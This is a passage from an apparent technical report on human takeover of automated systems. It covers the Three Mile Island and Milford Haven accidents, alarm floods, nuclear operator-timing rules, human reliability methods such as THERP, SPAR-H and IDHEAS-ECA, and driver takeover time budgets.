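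$$2.2f > 6.0(1-f), \qquad \text{so} \quad f > \frac{6.0}{8.2} \approx 73\%$$

Both figures come from observational studies of different doctors, and the estimated loss is especially uncertain. Taken at face value, they imply that a clinic that used AI in only two-thirds of its examinations would find adenomas in fewer patients than it did before it bought the system.

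## Automatic shutdowns and alarm floods in control rooms

Loss of manual skill matters less in a nuclear plant or a refinery than in a cockpit, because operators seldom have to take manual control at short notice. When a reading such as pressure or temperature passes a set limit, the plant shuts itself down, which engineers call an automatic trip. In a reactor, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds, and standby pumps start if the normal cooling has failed. Operators then have to confirm that each step worked, correct any that failed, and keep the plant stable.

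A trip is a handback in which the machine does the most urgent part itself. Unlike a moving car, a tripped reactor doesn't need steering, but it does need cooling, because radioactive decay in the fuel still produces about 6% of full power just after the trip and about 1% an hour later. In a reactor the size of the one at Three Mile Island, 1% is about 27 megawatts of heat. Pumps and valves must work for hours to remove it, and the operators have to notice if they fail.

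### A light that showed the command

Early on 28 March 1979, a main feedwater pump failed at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Less heat left the reactor, so the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically (Marsh, 2023, *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*). The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

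The control room had an indicator light for this valve. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether it had closed. The operators believed the valve had closed. The leak lasted more than two hours, although they could have stopped it at any time by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same pipe.

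Other instrument readings contradicted the light. btw.media lists hotter drain piping than normal, rising radiation in the reactor building, a sump filling with water and falling coolant pressure. But the light seemed to show directly whether the valve was closed. The written procedure for a stuck-open relief valve didn't help either, because it did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

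The operators also had to find a second fault, closed valves that were blocking the emergency feedwater meant to replace the failed supply. According to the inquiry's report, which Physics Today quotes, an operator noticed 14 seconds into the accident that the emergency pumps were running, but missed two lights showing that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valves and open them.

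More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instrument readings went off the scale. The alarm panel was hard to use even on ordinary days, when at least 52 alarms were always lit, according to a shift supervisor's testimony to the President's Commission. The firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never solved the problem. An operator had also complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978.

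### Why the operators cut the cooling water

The plant's emergency injection system started automatically and pumped 1,000 gallons (about 3,800 litres) of water per minute into the reactor's cooling circuit. The operators cut this to less than 100 gallons per minute because of the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the circuit that normally holds steam above water to cushion changes in pressure. They had learned to keep this level within limits and feared that the circuit was "going solid", meaning that water was filling the tank and removing the steam cushion.

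The level in the pressurizer is a good guide to the amount of water in the reactor only while the water elsewhere in the circuit stays liquid. The margin before it boils is

$$M = T_{\text{boil}}(p) - T$$

where T is the water's temperature and T_boil(p) is its boiling point at the current pressure p. As the leak lowered the pressure, the boiling point fell until M reached zero. Steam then formed in the circuit and pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. An operator who watched the level alone would have concluded that there was too much water. The falling pressure was the clue that the level could no longer be trusted.

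Much of the core was above the water for extended periods. The President's Commission estimated that the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods, although almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant. It also found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the injection. The crew of Air France 447 would also have done better to leave the controls alone.

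Some investigators concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause of the Three Mile Island accident, because the operators had turned down the emergency cooling. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the cooling had stayed on, but argued that this did not explain why the operators turned it down. The best evidence for its view is a September 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The same kind of relief valve stuck open there, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators also wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. Nothing serious followed, because they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was at only 9% power.

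When crews at two plants make the same mistake, their shared training and instructions are a more likely cause than individual carelessness. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, and an engineer at another utility also pointed out the danger more than a year before the accident. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told the plants what operators should do.

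### Milford Haven, 1994

The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, a processing unit kept running after a lightning storm disrupted the site on the morning of 24 July 1994, and someone had to decide whether to stop it. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists among the causes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not empty through that valve. The liquid eventually overfilled the flare system, which is meant to burn off surplus gas, and a pipe broke.

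HSE's investigators found that the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms evenly and done nothing else, each would have had 4.8 seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and respond. At a more realistic 30 seconds per alarm, they could have handled 44 between them, or 16% of the total.

So the operators were probably least likely to diagnose the problem in the last 11 minutes. They had a much better chance during the preceding hours, when they could have stopped the flow into the vessel or shut the unit down. HSE's list of failures includes attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it would have exposed the shut valve, whatever its indicator showed, but the control panel graphics gave no such overview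 of the process. As with the Royal Majesty's GPS, the operators needed an independent source of information to reveal the error.

### When alarms become a flood

Two industry documents set the usual limits for alarm rates. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, classes fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset as manageable and more than 100 as excessive. In the last minutes at Milford Haven, alarms came at a rate of about 125 per operator per ten minutes, more than 12 times the ISA threshold. These limits are conventions about workload, and an operator with nine alarms can still miss the most important one.

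The simplest remedy is to have fewer alarms. An alarm that requires no action only adds to the operator's workload, so many companies now review every alarm and ask what the operator should do about it. After Milford Haven, IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, called for a documented response to each alarm and no more alarms than the operator can effectively monitor. Fewer alarms would also have helped at Three Mile Island, where 52 alarms were lit during normal operation.

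Alarm priorities help operators decide what to read first only if few alarms have the top priority. A common target is about 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low. At those proportions, about 14 of 275 alarms would be high priority, which is still above the flood threshold for one operator but close to it for two.

Alarm suppression hides alarms that follow inevitably from an event the operator already knows about. If a pump stops, alarms for low flow, low pressure and low level downstream may add nothing. But an expected alarm can have a second cause. After the feedwater pump failed at Three Mile Island, a low water level in the steam generators was expected for a while, but it was also a sign that closed valves were blocking the emergency supply. Software that hid the low-level alarm indefinitely would have hidden that fault too. A safer version hides the alarm only for as long as the level should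 take to recover.

Researchers are also developing software that suggests a likely cause for an alarm flood by comparing its sequence of alarms with records of earlier floods. This suits upsets that happen often enough to leave good records, but it is less promising for a rare accident, which may have no match. A wrong suggestion could also do harm, because people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated aids, as Parasuraman and Manzey's review found.

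### Procedures that don't need a diagnosis

Older emergency procedures were based on events. Operators first had to identify what had gone wrong, such as a broken pipe, and then follow the instructions for that fault. The Three Mile Island crew could not have picked the right procedure, because they did not know they had a leak.

Symptom-based procedures start from measurements rather than a diagnosis. For example, they can tell operators to keep the injection on whenever the margin to boiling, M, is too small, whether the cause is a leak, a stuck valve or something unforeseen. In terms of the four steps of a takeover, the operator still has to notice the reading and act, but no longer has to understand the whole event before choosing a response. Operators would still have to explain the fault eventually to repair it, but they could do so with the core covered. Pilots who lose airspeed readings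 in cruise can likewise respond safely before they diagnose the fault. Symptom-based procedures do depend on correct readings and on operators who believe them.

### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear designers also reduce their dependence on operators by assuming that nobody will do anything useful for a set period after a fault. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, states the usual rule that when a fault develops quickly, safety systems should start automatically and no human action should be necessary for about 30 minutes. The United Nations regulation gives a driver ten seconds to take over.

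ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Such an analysis would give a different answer for every fault and plant. The rule is based on the premise that mistakes are most likely just after an event begins, when operators are under stress, face many alarms and don't yet know what is happening. The experiment in which surprised pilots carried out fewer of the stall recovery steps gives this premise some support, though it tested responses over seconds rather than minutes.

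The rule works as a calculation. Let T₁ be the moment when the control room first receives an indication that a safety system is needed, T_p the moment by which operators should have diagnosed the problem and planned a response, and T₃ the latest moment at which the system can start and still make the plant safe. All times are in minutes. The designer may assume that operators begin to act at

$$T_2 = \max(T_1 + 30,\; T_p)$$

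and must show that they will finish before T₃. Suppose that the indication comes at minute 0, diagnosis takes 18 minutes, carrying out the action takes 10, and the system must start by minute 50. The designer assumes that operators begin at minute 30 and finish at minute 40, which leaves a margin of 10. If diagnosis took 35 minutes, they would finish at minute 45. If the system had to start by minute 25, the designer should make it automatic.

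Regulators start the 30-minute period at different points. WENRA, the association of European nuclear regulators, counts from the initiating event, while ONR counts from the indication. If a fault takes ten minutes to trigger an indication, operators have only 20 minutes under WENRA's wording. For actions out in the plant, International Atomic Energy Agency guidance suggests 60 minutes instead of 30.

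More time alone would not have saved the reactor at Three Mile Island, where the leak lasted more than two hours. ONR also expects that, during the 30 minutes, operators should be able to start a safety system or help one that has failed, but should not be able to disable or turn down one that is responding correctly to a continuing demand. Such a block would have stopped the operators from cutting the injection during that period. It assumes that the signal calling for the system is correct, so it relies on the sensors instead of the operators.

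The rule is a design assumption, and staff may still act sooner. ONR accepts quicker responses at existing plants if the company running the plant can justify them, and does not require the 30 minutes in probabilistic risk estimates, which use realistic times. Its clearest exception is a crane driver, who might be credited with stopping the crane in far less than 30 minutes because the driver is already in control, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the response is always to stop.

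By those criteria, the driver of a Level 3 car might not qualify as an exception. A takeover request is a clear signal, but the driver may have been reading and has to choose between braking and steering. Most road hazards leave no time for a 30-minute rule, but the comparison shows that nuclear regulators expect a quick response only from someone already doing the task.

### How fast crews respond in simulators

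The American standard ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (ANSI, 1994), sets the minimum times that a design must allow before its safety analysis can rely on an operator's action. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, the 1984 edition gave simple timing rules, with deliberately cautious margins, for choosing between operators and automatic systems.

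In a 1979 report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Haas and Bott assessed the data available to support a draft of the standard and found few response times from real emergencies. The NRC therefore paid for a series of training-simulator experiments, which Krois and Haas (1985) describe in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*. Crews of four or five operators faced a set of emergencies during their regular training, without knowing in advance which ones. The researchers measured the time from the first sign of trouble to the first correct action by anyone in the crew.

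Response time, like takeover time in a car, covers only the period before the response begins. A crew that made a correct first move could get a good response time even if it later mistakenly turned down the emergency injection, as operators did at Three Mile Island. Crews in a scheduled training session also expect something to go wrong, so they probably respond faster than a crew on an ordinary night shift would.

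Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) found in *Criteria for safety-related nuclear-power-plant operator actions* that operators left out more than 5% of the actions examined in the first exercises on boiling-water reactors, although the data were limited. If a procedure had ten such actions and operators skipped each one independently 5% of the time, they would complete all ten only about 60% of the time. The true figure could be higher because a crew that misreads the situation may skip several related steps, which concentrates the omissions in fewer crews. More experienced crews responded faster, but the correlation was weak.

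In *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1984), the programme's final report, Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues acknowledged that response times and omissions did not show which actions the plant required or what the rest of the system should be doing meanwhile. They proposed a computer model to predict the spread of times a crew would need to complete an action correctly. Later experiments also scored crews by the state of the plant, for example by how long the margin to boiling stayed below 40 degrees. That measure would have revealed the mistake at Three Mile Island however quickly the operators had acted.

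The NRC never turned this work into a rule of its own, and its *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* explains why. In 1982, NRC staff estimated that automating half of the operators' early actions and a fifth of their later ones would remove only about 7% of the risk they attributed to operator error, partly because automatic systems already performed 90% of the early actions. The estimate assumed that trained operators fail about ten times as often in the first, stressful period as they do later. The staff considered the change worth pursuing but warned that their cost-benefit score could be wrong by a factor of ten to 100 in either direction.

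In 1997 the NRC alerted licence holders that more plants were changing their operators' actions, in some cases by having people take over work from automatic systems. In 2000 it closed the question of a time criterion without adding a requirement. It cited better training, simulators that match the individual plant, symptom-based procedures and a completed safety examination of every operating plant, none of which sets a minimum time.

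## Estimating operator error under time pressure

The NRC never set a minimum response time, but engineers who calculate a plant's accident risk still need a figure for the chance that its operators fail. Human reliability analysis supplies it. An analyst lists what people could get wrong, builds those failures into the plant's risk model and assigns each a human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task under defined conditions. In principle this is a simple proportion:

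$$\text{HEP} = \frac{\text{number of failures}}{\text{number of opportunities to fail}}$$

Analysts can estimate the error rate for a daily task by counting how often people attempt it and how often they get it wrong. There is almost nothing to count for an emergency that a plant has never had, so analysts rely on tables, curves and judgement.

### How operator failure enters the risk calculation

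Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC, give an example in which operators must isolate a reactor's coolant system from the system that removes leftover heat. They fail if they do not restore power to the control circuits (probability 0.01), do not restore signal power (0.01), or leave both of two valves open. The chance of failing to close the first valve is 0.01 and the chance for the second is 0.5, so the total is

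$$0.01 + 0.01 + (0.01 \times 0.5) = 0.025$$

If the plant needed this isolation once in 100 years, its operators would fail at it about once in 4,000 years. The risk model combines this figure with the chances that pumps, valves and other equipment fail.

The second valve's 0.5 is probably a conditional probability, the chance that someone who has missed the first valve also misses the second. Analysts call this link between errors dependence. One common rule for high dependence turns a probability P into (1 + P)/2, which gives 0.505 when P is 0.01. Treating the two valves as independent would have made the chance of missing both 0.0001 instead of 0.005. Counting three pilots who share a false belief as three separate safeguards would be the same mistake.

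Kelly and Boring put average human performance at between one error in 100 attempts and one in 1,000, and poor performance at one in ten or worse. They note that hardware is typically far more reliable, and that it is tempting but unrealistic to assume lower error rates for people.

### Diagnosis against the clock

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) grew out of studies of weapons work at Sandia National Laboratories in the 1950s. Its reference work, Sandia's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, reached its final form in 1983. An analyst splits a task into small steps, looks up an error probability for each, and multiplies it by up to ten for stress or inexperience. After adjusting for dependence between steps, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure. According to Kelly and Boring,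 the figures come from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, supplemented by expert estimates.

For diagnosis, THERP uses a curve that depends only on the time since the event, with failure certain at first and less likely as the minutes pass. The table gives the values usually quoted for a control-room crew facing a single abnormal event. The averages in the last column are calculated from the other figures.

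| Minutes since the event | Median chance of no correct diagnosis | 5th to 95th percentile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | | |
| 10 | 10% | 1% to 100% | 27% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 2.7% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% | 0.27% |
| 60 | 0.01% | 0.0003% to 0.3% | 0.085% |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.001% | 0.00003% to 0.03% | 0.0085% |

The range comes from an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. It is 10 for the values at 10 to 30 minutes and 30 for the later ones. Risk models generally need the average, and for a log-normal distribution with error factor F that is

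$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times \exp\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ln F}{1.645}\right)^2\right]$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile. The difference matters for decisions about time. Judged by the medians, waiting from minute 30 to minute 60 makes failure ten times less likely. Judged by the averages, it makes failure only about three times less likely, because the later estimate is so uncertain.

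On the curve, the median chance of failure falls to 0.1% by 30 minutes, which seems to support the 30-minute convention. But the curve is based on expert consensus rather than measured diagnosis times, so it is weak evidence for any particular number of minutes. For a second abnormal event, the handbook adds ten minutes.

The curve also leaves out the crew's experience and what the displays show. On this curve, the 20-minute delay at Davis-Besse would be unusual and the delay of more than two hours at Three Mile Island extremely rare. Yet both happened within 18 months of each other, which suggests that the misleading instruments mattered more than time.

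### A curve for each kind of thinking

The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry, took a different approach in its human cognitive reliability model of 1984. It assumes that what matters is how the available time compares with the time a typical crew needs. The chance that a crew has not responded by time t is

$$P(t) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{(t/T_{1/2}) - \gamma}{\eta}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

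Here T½ is the median response time, which the analyst adjusts for the crew's experience, the stress and the quality of the displays. The constant γ is the earliest time at which anyone responds, as a fraction of the median, so P is 1 before then. The constant η sets how widely the responses spread out after that, and β sets the shape of the curve.

The model's constants depend on the kind of thinking the task requires. Skilled routine needs almost no thought. Rule-following means recognising a situation and applying a known procedure. Unfamiliar reasoning means working out a response without a known procedure. The table uses the constants usually quoted.

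| Kind of response | η | γ | β | Crews that have not responded by twice the median | Time needed to get this down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled routine | 0.407 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8% | 2.2 × median |
| Rule-following | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 12% | 3.9 × median |
| Unfamiliar reasoning | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 19% | 5.8 × median |

For skilled routine at twice the median, the term in brackets is (2 − 0.7)/0.407 = 3.19. Raised to the power 1.2, this is about 4.03, and exp(−4.03) is 0.018. At the median, all three sets of constants give 50%, as the definition requires. This makes an error in copying the constants unlikely, but it doesn't show whether real crews follow the curves.

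If the typical crew needs five minutes, the model predicts that 1% of crews will still not have responded after about 11 minutes for a skilled routine, or after 29 minutes for unfamiliar reasoning. Designers who know only the typical response time therefore know little about how long the slow crews take. In the log-normal example for drivers who had been reading, about 4% have not responded by twice the median time, which is between the model's figures for skilled routine and rule-following.

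Kelly and Boring date the institute's best-known simulator programme, the Operator Reliability Experiments, to 1989, so the original constants cannot have come from it. A later version of the model uses data from those experiments. Kelly and Boring also warn that time-based methods do not reveal harmful actions. At Three Mile Island, the crew's response did far more damage than no response would have done. A low chance of non-response is therefore weak evidence that the crew will do the right thing.

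### Multiplying up from a base rate

SPAR-H, which the NRC uses to assess events at plants, simplifies THERP and drops its long lists of small steps. An analyst starts with a base rate of 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for an action, then multiplies it for each of eight conditions. The worksheets that Kelly and Boring reproduce give these multipliers for diagnosis while the reactor is at power:

| Condition | Worst level with a multiplier | Best level |
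|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate: 10 | More than twice the usual time, and over 30 minutes: 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme: 5 | Normal: 1 |
| Complexity | Highly complex: 5 | Obvious diagnosis: 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low: 10 | High: 0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available: 50 | Based on symptoms: 0.5 |
| Displays and controls | Missing or misleading: 50 | Good: 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded: 5 | Normal: 1 |
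| Work processes | Poor: 2 | Good: 0.8 |

If the operator has too little time or is unfit, the method sets the probability of failure at 100%. "Barely adequate" time means at most about two-thirds of the time the diagnosis usually takes.

Take a highly complex diagnosis with barely adequate time under extreme stress. The multipliers combine to 10 × 5 × 5 = 250, and 0.01 × 250 is 2.5, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions make failure more likely, SPAR-H therefore applies a correction. With N for the base rate and M for the combined multiplier,

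$$\text{HEP} = \frac{N M}{N(M-1)+1} = \frac{0.01 \times 250}{0.01 \times 249 + 1} = \frac{2.5}{3.49} \approx 0.72$$

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability. A base rate of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 250 gives 250 to 99. That is 250 failures in every 349 attempts, or 72% again.

*The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* gives another reason for the correction. The conditions overlap, so an analyst may count the same influence twice. In this example, the crew may be under extreme stress because it has so little time. If the analyst counted only time and complexity, the result would be 0.01 × 10 × 5, or 50%.

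The correction applies only once there are three adverse conditions, so making conditions worse can lower the estimated probability of failure. With barely adequate time and an inexperienced crew, the combined multiplier is 100 and the estimate is 100%. Adding high stress, which has a multiplier of 2, triggers the correction and lowers the estimate to 67%.

The worksheets also add the probabilities of failing at the diagnosis and at the action, which is accurate only when both are small. Under the same three conditions, the action has a 20% chance of failure, so the sum is 92%. If the two failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 77%. Both quirks matter little at the low probabilities in most risk models, but they distort estimates for the emergencies in which a human fallback is most likely to fail.

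A larger problem is that the method can account for a misleading display only if the analyst already knows that the display misleads. Someone who fills in the worksheet for Three Mile Island with hindsight would mark the valve indicator as misleading (50), the procedure as incomplete (20) and the time as ample (0.01), which gives a chance of failure of 0.01 × 50 × 20 × 0.01, or 10%. An analyst who filled it in before the accident, believing that the indicator and the procedure were sound, would have put the chance at 0.01%.

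### What IDHEAS-ECA changed

The NRC's commissioners had asked for either a single method or guidance on which method to use when. According to NRC documents, the agency's staff also wanted to cover situations outside the scope of the older methods. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the staff's method and replaced a 2020 version.

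IDHEAS-ECA replaces the division between diagnosis and action with five functions: detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding, acting, and coordinating between teams. The first four closely match the steps of a takeover. For each function that a task requires, the analyst considers how it could fail and which conditions make that more likely. A driver who never hears a takeover request and one who hears it but misreads the road would both count as failed diagnoses in SPAR-H, but in IDHEAS-ECA the first would be a failure to detect and the second a failure to understand.

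The method also separates running out of time from making a mistake with enough time. If P_c is the chance of a mistake and P_t the chance that the crew needs more time than it has, then

$$\text{HEP} = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$$

Suppose a crew needs ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of three, and has exactly 15 minutes. If the times follow a bell curve, about 5% of crews run out of time. If the 15 minutes is itself an estimate with a standard deviation of two, the figure rises to about 8%. Adding a 1% chance of a mistake brings the total to about 9%. Comparing only the averages would hide this risk, because it shows a comfortable margin of five minutes.

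The 2022 report comes with software and an appendix of data on human error, and NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) Presentations and Papers* (2022) lists a paper on the database. This makes the basis of the estimates more visible than that of THERP's diagnosis curve. But the system still relies partly on judgement, since a related method for plants at full power takes its error probabilities from a panel of experts.

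Using the method also takes judgement. By 2024, NRC staff applying it to the agency's own risk models had found they needed clearer instructions for assessing mistakes in thinking, and colleagues were writing a desktop guide. Guidance on uncertainty about timing and on how crews recover from errors was still in progress or planned.

### Checking the predictions against crews

The most direct way to test estimates of operator error is to predict how crews will do and then watch them. In an international study at the Halden research simulator in Norway, 14 licensed European crews faced two kinds of emergency, a burst tube in a steam generator and a loss of feedwater. Without knowing the results, 13 teams of analysts estimated the chance of failure and named the conditions they expected to cause trouble. Independent experts then compared these predictions with the crews' performance, according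 to the NRC. They looked at nine actions in the tube scenarios, which Bye, Lois and colleagues cover in *International HRA Empirical Study*, and four in the feedwater scenarios.

Fourteen crews are too few to check most of the estimates. By the formula used earlier for experiments without crashes, an action at which no crew failed could still have a true failure rate of up to 19%, so the result is consistent with an estimate of either 10% or 0.01%. The test is much more informative about hard actions. If a method gave an action a 1% chance of failure and half the crews failed, the method would clearly be wrong. The experts therefore compared the estimates with how difficult each action had proved to be. This tests whether a method ranks the actions correctly more than whether its probabilities are correct.

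The teams in the international study mostly used different methods, so it was hard to tell whether a weakness came from the method or from the people using it. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) addressed this in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* by giving each method to more than one team. Comparing teams that used the same method showed which parts of it analysts applied differently. The NRC says that concern about the variation between analysts led it to make reducing that variation a goal of the IDHEAS work.

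Estimates from these methods can vary widely with the analyst's judgments. For example, two analysts could use SPAR-H for the same diagnosis and get very different results. If one marks the time as barely adequate, the stress as extreme and the task as highly complex, the error probability is 72%. If the other marks the time as normal, the stress as high and the task as moderately complex (the last two each have a multiplier of 2), it is 4%. The analysts are only a step or so apart on each rating, but the first result is 18 times the second. In the cognitive reliability model, the estimate at twice the median time changes by a factor of more than ten depending on whether the analyst classes the task as skilled routine or unfamiliar reasoning.

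Agreement between methods doesn't necessarily make an estimate more reliable, because the methods may rely on the same old data and expert guesses. SPAR-H takes its base rates from THERP, and *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces most of SPAR-H's multipliers there too. Boring and Blackman wrote the paper because the method's own documentation did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from.

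### Why expert judgement stays in the numbers

Measuring a low failure rate takes many attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a crew fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. With 14 crews, that is more than 200 emergencies each, and by then the crews would no longer be surprised. Practice would also make them better than the operators whose performance the researchers wanted to estimate.

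Simulator data can correct estimates of the more common errors. In simulator exercises in the early 1980s, operators omitted more than 5% of the actions examined. This suggests a much higher error rate than SPAR-H's base rate for an action, which is 0.1% and rises only to 0.5% under extreme stress. But the comparison is rough, because the data were limited and an omission doesn't always mean the whole task failed.

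An analyst also has to make several judgements, most of them before any calculation starts. Kohlhepp (2005), whose participants included Alan Swain, the main author of THERP, lists which actions to model, which method to use, how stressed the operators will be, how long they will take, and whether the final figure looks reasonable. Better data on human error would improve the tables but would not settle most of these questions for a particular plant.

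When data are missing, analysts ask experts for estimates. Kelly and Boring caution that people who know a task well may be poor at expressing that knowledge as probabilities, and that one confident expert can sway a group. In the NRC procedure they describe for equipment failures, each expert gives a worst case and a typical case instead of a single number, and states their assumptions. This shows the uncertainty without removing it. They also say that an expert's estimate should not replace measured data.

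### What a rough estimate can support

The usual defence of these methods is that they can be useful without being precise. Swain and Guttmann (1980) claimed only that the probabilities in their draft THERP handbook, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, should be adequate for judging the "relative merits" of equipment, procedures and operating practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". If every estimate is five times too low, the ranking of the operator's tasks from most to least dangerous stays the same.

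In screening, an analyst first gives an action a deliberately pessimistic error probability, such as 0.5. If the plant's total risk hardly changes, the action needs no further study, and the exact value doesn't matter. This is probably the safest use of a human error probability, as long as the analyst hasn't overlooked the action.

Ranking becomes less reliable when the errors differ from one estimate to the next. Suppose two actions have estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and each estimate is log-normal with an error factor of 10. If the errors are independent, the chance that the ranking is wrong is

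$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\ln 10}{\sqrt{2} \times 1.40}\right) \approx 12\%$$

where Φ has the same meaning as in the takeover-time example and 1.40 is the standard deviation of each logarithm, ln 10 divided by 1.645. If the estimates differ by a factor of three, the chance of a wrong ranking is about 29%. Analysts can therefore trust large gaps much more than small ones.

The defence is weakest when a designer must choose between a person and a machine, because an error shared by all the human estimates no longer cancels out. Suppose an automatic system fails in 0.3% of emergencies, and operators would have 30 minutes to diagnose the problem. At THERP's median error rate of 0.1%, the operators look three times as reliable as the machine. At its average of 0.27%, the two are about equal, and at the top of its range the operators fail more than three times as often.

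## Designs and rules that give people more time or need them less

A designer can change what the person has to do instead of estimating how often they will fail. Designs range from a person driving the whole time with automation as a backup to a car driving itself with a person needed only to answer a question.

### The person drives and the automation backs up

In one design, the driver steers and brakes, and the automation steps in only when the driver fails. Automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled in the Tempe car, already works this way. The design mainly helps drivers notice hazards, because steering and braking give them a reason to watch the road.

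*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) tested a backup system that tracked drivers' eyes. In the study, 91 students at Delft University of Technology drove a desktop simulator for just under three minutes while doing a memory task on a laptop. Some supervised partial automation, some drove by hand, and the rest drove with the backup. If they looked away for three seconds, the car could take over the steering and slow down. For half of the backup drivers, it did so only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something.

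In every drive, a fallen tree appeared about five seconds ahead and a stalled motorcycle about two seconds ahead. The researchers programmed the automation to drive straight into both.

| Condition | Encounters with an obstacle | Driver made no attempt to respond | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising the automation | 52 | 16 (31%) | At least 16 |
| Backup whenever the driver looked away | 52 | 0 | 12 (23%) |
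| Backup only if there was also a danger | 50 | 3 (6%) | 33 (66%) |
| Driving by hand | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Cabrall and colleagues emphasise that drivers with a backup rarely failed to try to respond. But those drivers still collided in 45 of 102 encounters. In 19 of these collisions, they were trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. Prototype malfunctions caused another 18.

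The malfunctions are weak evidence about the design, but the other 19 collisions show a risk of having a backup take control, because it also has to hand control back. Because of a software error, a distracted driver had to look at the road for four seconds before the system counted them as attentive again, while the motorcycle was only two seconds away. Emergency braking largely avoids this problem because the driver keeps control of the steering.

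The version that also checked for danger controlled the car 17% of the time instead of 56%, and drivers were more satisfied with it when they could see its status. It had almost three times as many collisions, but the researchers concluded that it was no less safe because drivers spent about the same time off the road with both versions. The simpler version probably had fewer collisions because it slowed the car every time the driver looked away, which also annoyed people. Reducing false alarms may therefore have made the system somewhat less protective.

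### How much notice to give

In a Level 3 car, more notice helps with every step of a takeover after the driver has noticed the request. Researchers now often express the time budget as a sum:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver's first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues listed 11 experiments in their 2026 review, which recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten with usable takeover times, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, leaving an average buffer of 6.00 seconds.

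That average depends heavily on which budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the 11 experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Wu and colleagues recommended 15 seconds in one of these, and excluding that experiment lowers the average buffer to about 5.3 seconds.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, looked for the best buffer, meaning the time left in the budget after the driver takes over. They used the simulator experiment in which 57 people each took over nine times. Drivers with buffers of five to six seconds braked and steered most gently and felt safest. But everyone had a seven-second budget, so a driver had a long buffer only if they took over quickly. Quick drivers may have been better at taking over, so the experiment can't show that giving a slow driver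 more time would have the same effect.

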